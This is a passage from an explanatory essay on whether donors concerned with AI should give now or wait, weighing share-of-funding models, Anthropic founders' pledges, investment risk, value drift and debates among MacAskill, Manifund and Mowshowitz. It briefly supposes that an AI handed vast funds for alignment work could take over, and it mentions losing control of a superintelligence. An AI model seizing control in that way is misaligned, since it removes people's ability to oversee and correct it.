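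Her share falls only because other people start giving. It would still be 1% if everyone's money grew 100 times instead of ten.

### Does impact follow a donor's share?

Manifund's "simple model" assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of funding. For a donor who is small relative to the total, this is equivalent to assuming that the good done by all donors together rises with the logarithm of what they spend. The next table tests that assumption. Other donors give $1 billion now and $1 trillion later, as in Manifund's example. The good that the donor does by giving now is set to 1.

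| How the total good depends on total spending | $1 billion now | $10 billion later | $10 billion later, if every dollar buys 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| With the square root | 1 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| With the logarithm | 1 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

If value grows with the logarithm of spending, giving now is about 70 times better than waiting, and cheap AI labour doesn't strengthen the case for waiting because it is equally cheap for everyone. If value grows with the square root of spending, giving now is better if prices stay the same, as Manifund argues, but waiting is better if AI makes each dollar go 100 times as far, as MacAskill and Davidson argue. The two sides could therefore agree about investment returns, AI labour and other donors and still disagree about when to give if they assume different functions.

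Different causes fit different rows of the table. Political campaigns compete for the same voters, so a candidate gains little from ten times as much money if her opponent also has ten times as much. The benefit of vaccination is close to proportional to spending until nearly every child has had the vaccine. Technical safety research may have a threshold, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, so that extra money is worth a great deal just below the threshold and almost nothing once researchers have solved the problem.

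Manifund's example of a large opportunity fits the share rule better than the conclusion. Manifund expects about $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and thinks wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. They probably would be, but $100 million would be only 0.5% of that spending. The amount spent on elections shows that a donor could spend hundreds of millions quickly, which MacAskill doesn't deny, but it isn't evidence that the money would lead to better leaders.

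### How much will other donors give?

The $100 billion a year is a guess, though large sums are clearly coming. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80% of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion. After the company went public at $1.5 trillion, KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the pledge at $112 billion. This supports Manifund's claim that other donors' money is growing along with AI shares.

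KSL also cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If a tenth of that went to the cause in Manifund's example, the donor's share would fall from 50% to about 18%, assuming that everyone's money grew at the same rate. Under the logarithmic rule, giving now would then be 3.6 times better than waiting, rather than 70 times better. That advantage would disappear if a decision made during the transition mattered four times as much as one made today.

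The money may also arrive slowly or not at all. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warned that distributing so much money is hard.

According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, concluded in December 2025 that a dollar is worth more to a charity now if a lot of money will reach it next year. This reverses Trammell's argument that it made sense for a patient donor in 2020 to give late because she could expect others to spend early. If a donor expects others to give late, she has a reason to give early, however patient she is.

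If she does wait, the same reasoning affects what she should own. Suppose AI stocks are equally likely to boom or bust, and that future donors' $100 billion becomes $1 trillion in the boom and $10 billion in the bust. If she has $1 billion in the same stocks, she can give 1% as much as they can in either case. If her $1 billion is in safe bonds that only keep their value, she can give 0.1% as much in the boom and 10% as much in the bust, an average of about 5%. Under the share rule, she should therefore avoid the stocks that MacAskill and Davidson expect to do so well, whereas she should buy them if good rises in proportion to spending.

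Some critics doubt that the high returns are available to everyone. One reader of Manifund's reply objected that people who can reliably earn such returns should start a trading firm. Another reader pointed out in the forum discussion that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the podcast. His case doesn't require certainty, since a 20% chance of growing fiftyfold has the same average return as a certain tenfold gain. But if the money is likely to grow only in futures where everyone else is rich too, the average return exaggerates the benefit of waiting.

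### Keeping the money and the purpose

A donor who waits also has to keep ownership of the money and still want to give it away. The collapse of FTX shows how quickly a fund can disappear, even without superintelligence. A government might confiscate large fortunes during the transition, or the owners' legal rights might stop mattering, as critics of Trammell and Patel fear.

Value drift is the risk that the donor, or whoever inherits control of the fund, gradually stops caring about its original purpose. If the yearly risk is 3%, the purpose has an 86% chance of surviving five years but only a 5% chance of surviving a century. Drift is therefore a much more serious objection to the old kind of patient philanthropy than to waiting until the 2030s. However, the yearly risk might be higher for a person whose wealth has just grown a hundredfold and whose friends are now mostly other billionaires.

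MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could irrevocably give their money to independent foundations whose constitutions bind them to a purpose. This guards against greed but makes it harder to redirect the money in light of new information. For example, a foundation required to spend everything on research into today's AI systems would be of little use if different systems turned out to be the dangerous ones.

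### Before the transition or during it

Zvi Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". In a passage quoted in the forum discussion, he argues that by the time the money has grown, humanity will either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of funding and no important decisions left. He adds that investing in AI speeds up the danger. His argument is convincing against keeping money until after superintelligence, but MacAskill wants to spend it while the outcome is still open. That plan works only if this period lasts long enough and donors recognise it.

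Carol N (2026), writing for Manifund, traces part of the disagreement to MacAskill's view that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, which leads him to put less emphasis on preventing extinction than Zvi does. A donor who wants to influence how people divide up space, or what rights digital minds have, may well learn more by waiting until governments are writing those laws. A donor who mainly fears losing control of the first superintelligence has less reason to wait.

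Relying on AI labour is also risky for the donor. Manifund objects that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over. This objection is strongest for alignment research, because the donor would have to trust the AI before the research had shown whether she could. It is weaker for a vaccine, which people can test without trusting its designer.

Some work has to start early in any case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building up AI safety research in China, which will probably take a long time. The reader who quotes Zvi also mentions growing crops in nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He or she thinks the danger of nuclear war and pandemics will rise as AGI approaches. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that people can't leave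 all the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems.

MacAskill accepts much of this. According to Manifund, he thinks the best use of money now is often whatever will let donors give more and give more effectively at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do this, because they create organisations and teach donors what works. If that is right, much of the apparent gap between 5% and 30–50% comes from a disagreement about how much money can usefully be spent on such preparation.

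Nobody has measured how the cost of reducing risk changes over time, which a donor needs to know to compare e₁ with e₀. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent defence of waiting, admits that no simple model or empirical finding describes this change. How fast a foundation can spend is easier to investigate. In Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm scenario, the funder can spend 10% of her money in six months or 20% in a year. If a donor's fund grew tenfold but she could give away only a tenth of it before the outcome was settled, she would spend no more on changing that outcome than she could have spent at the start.
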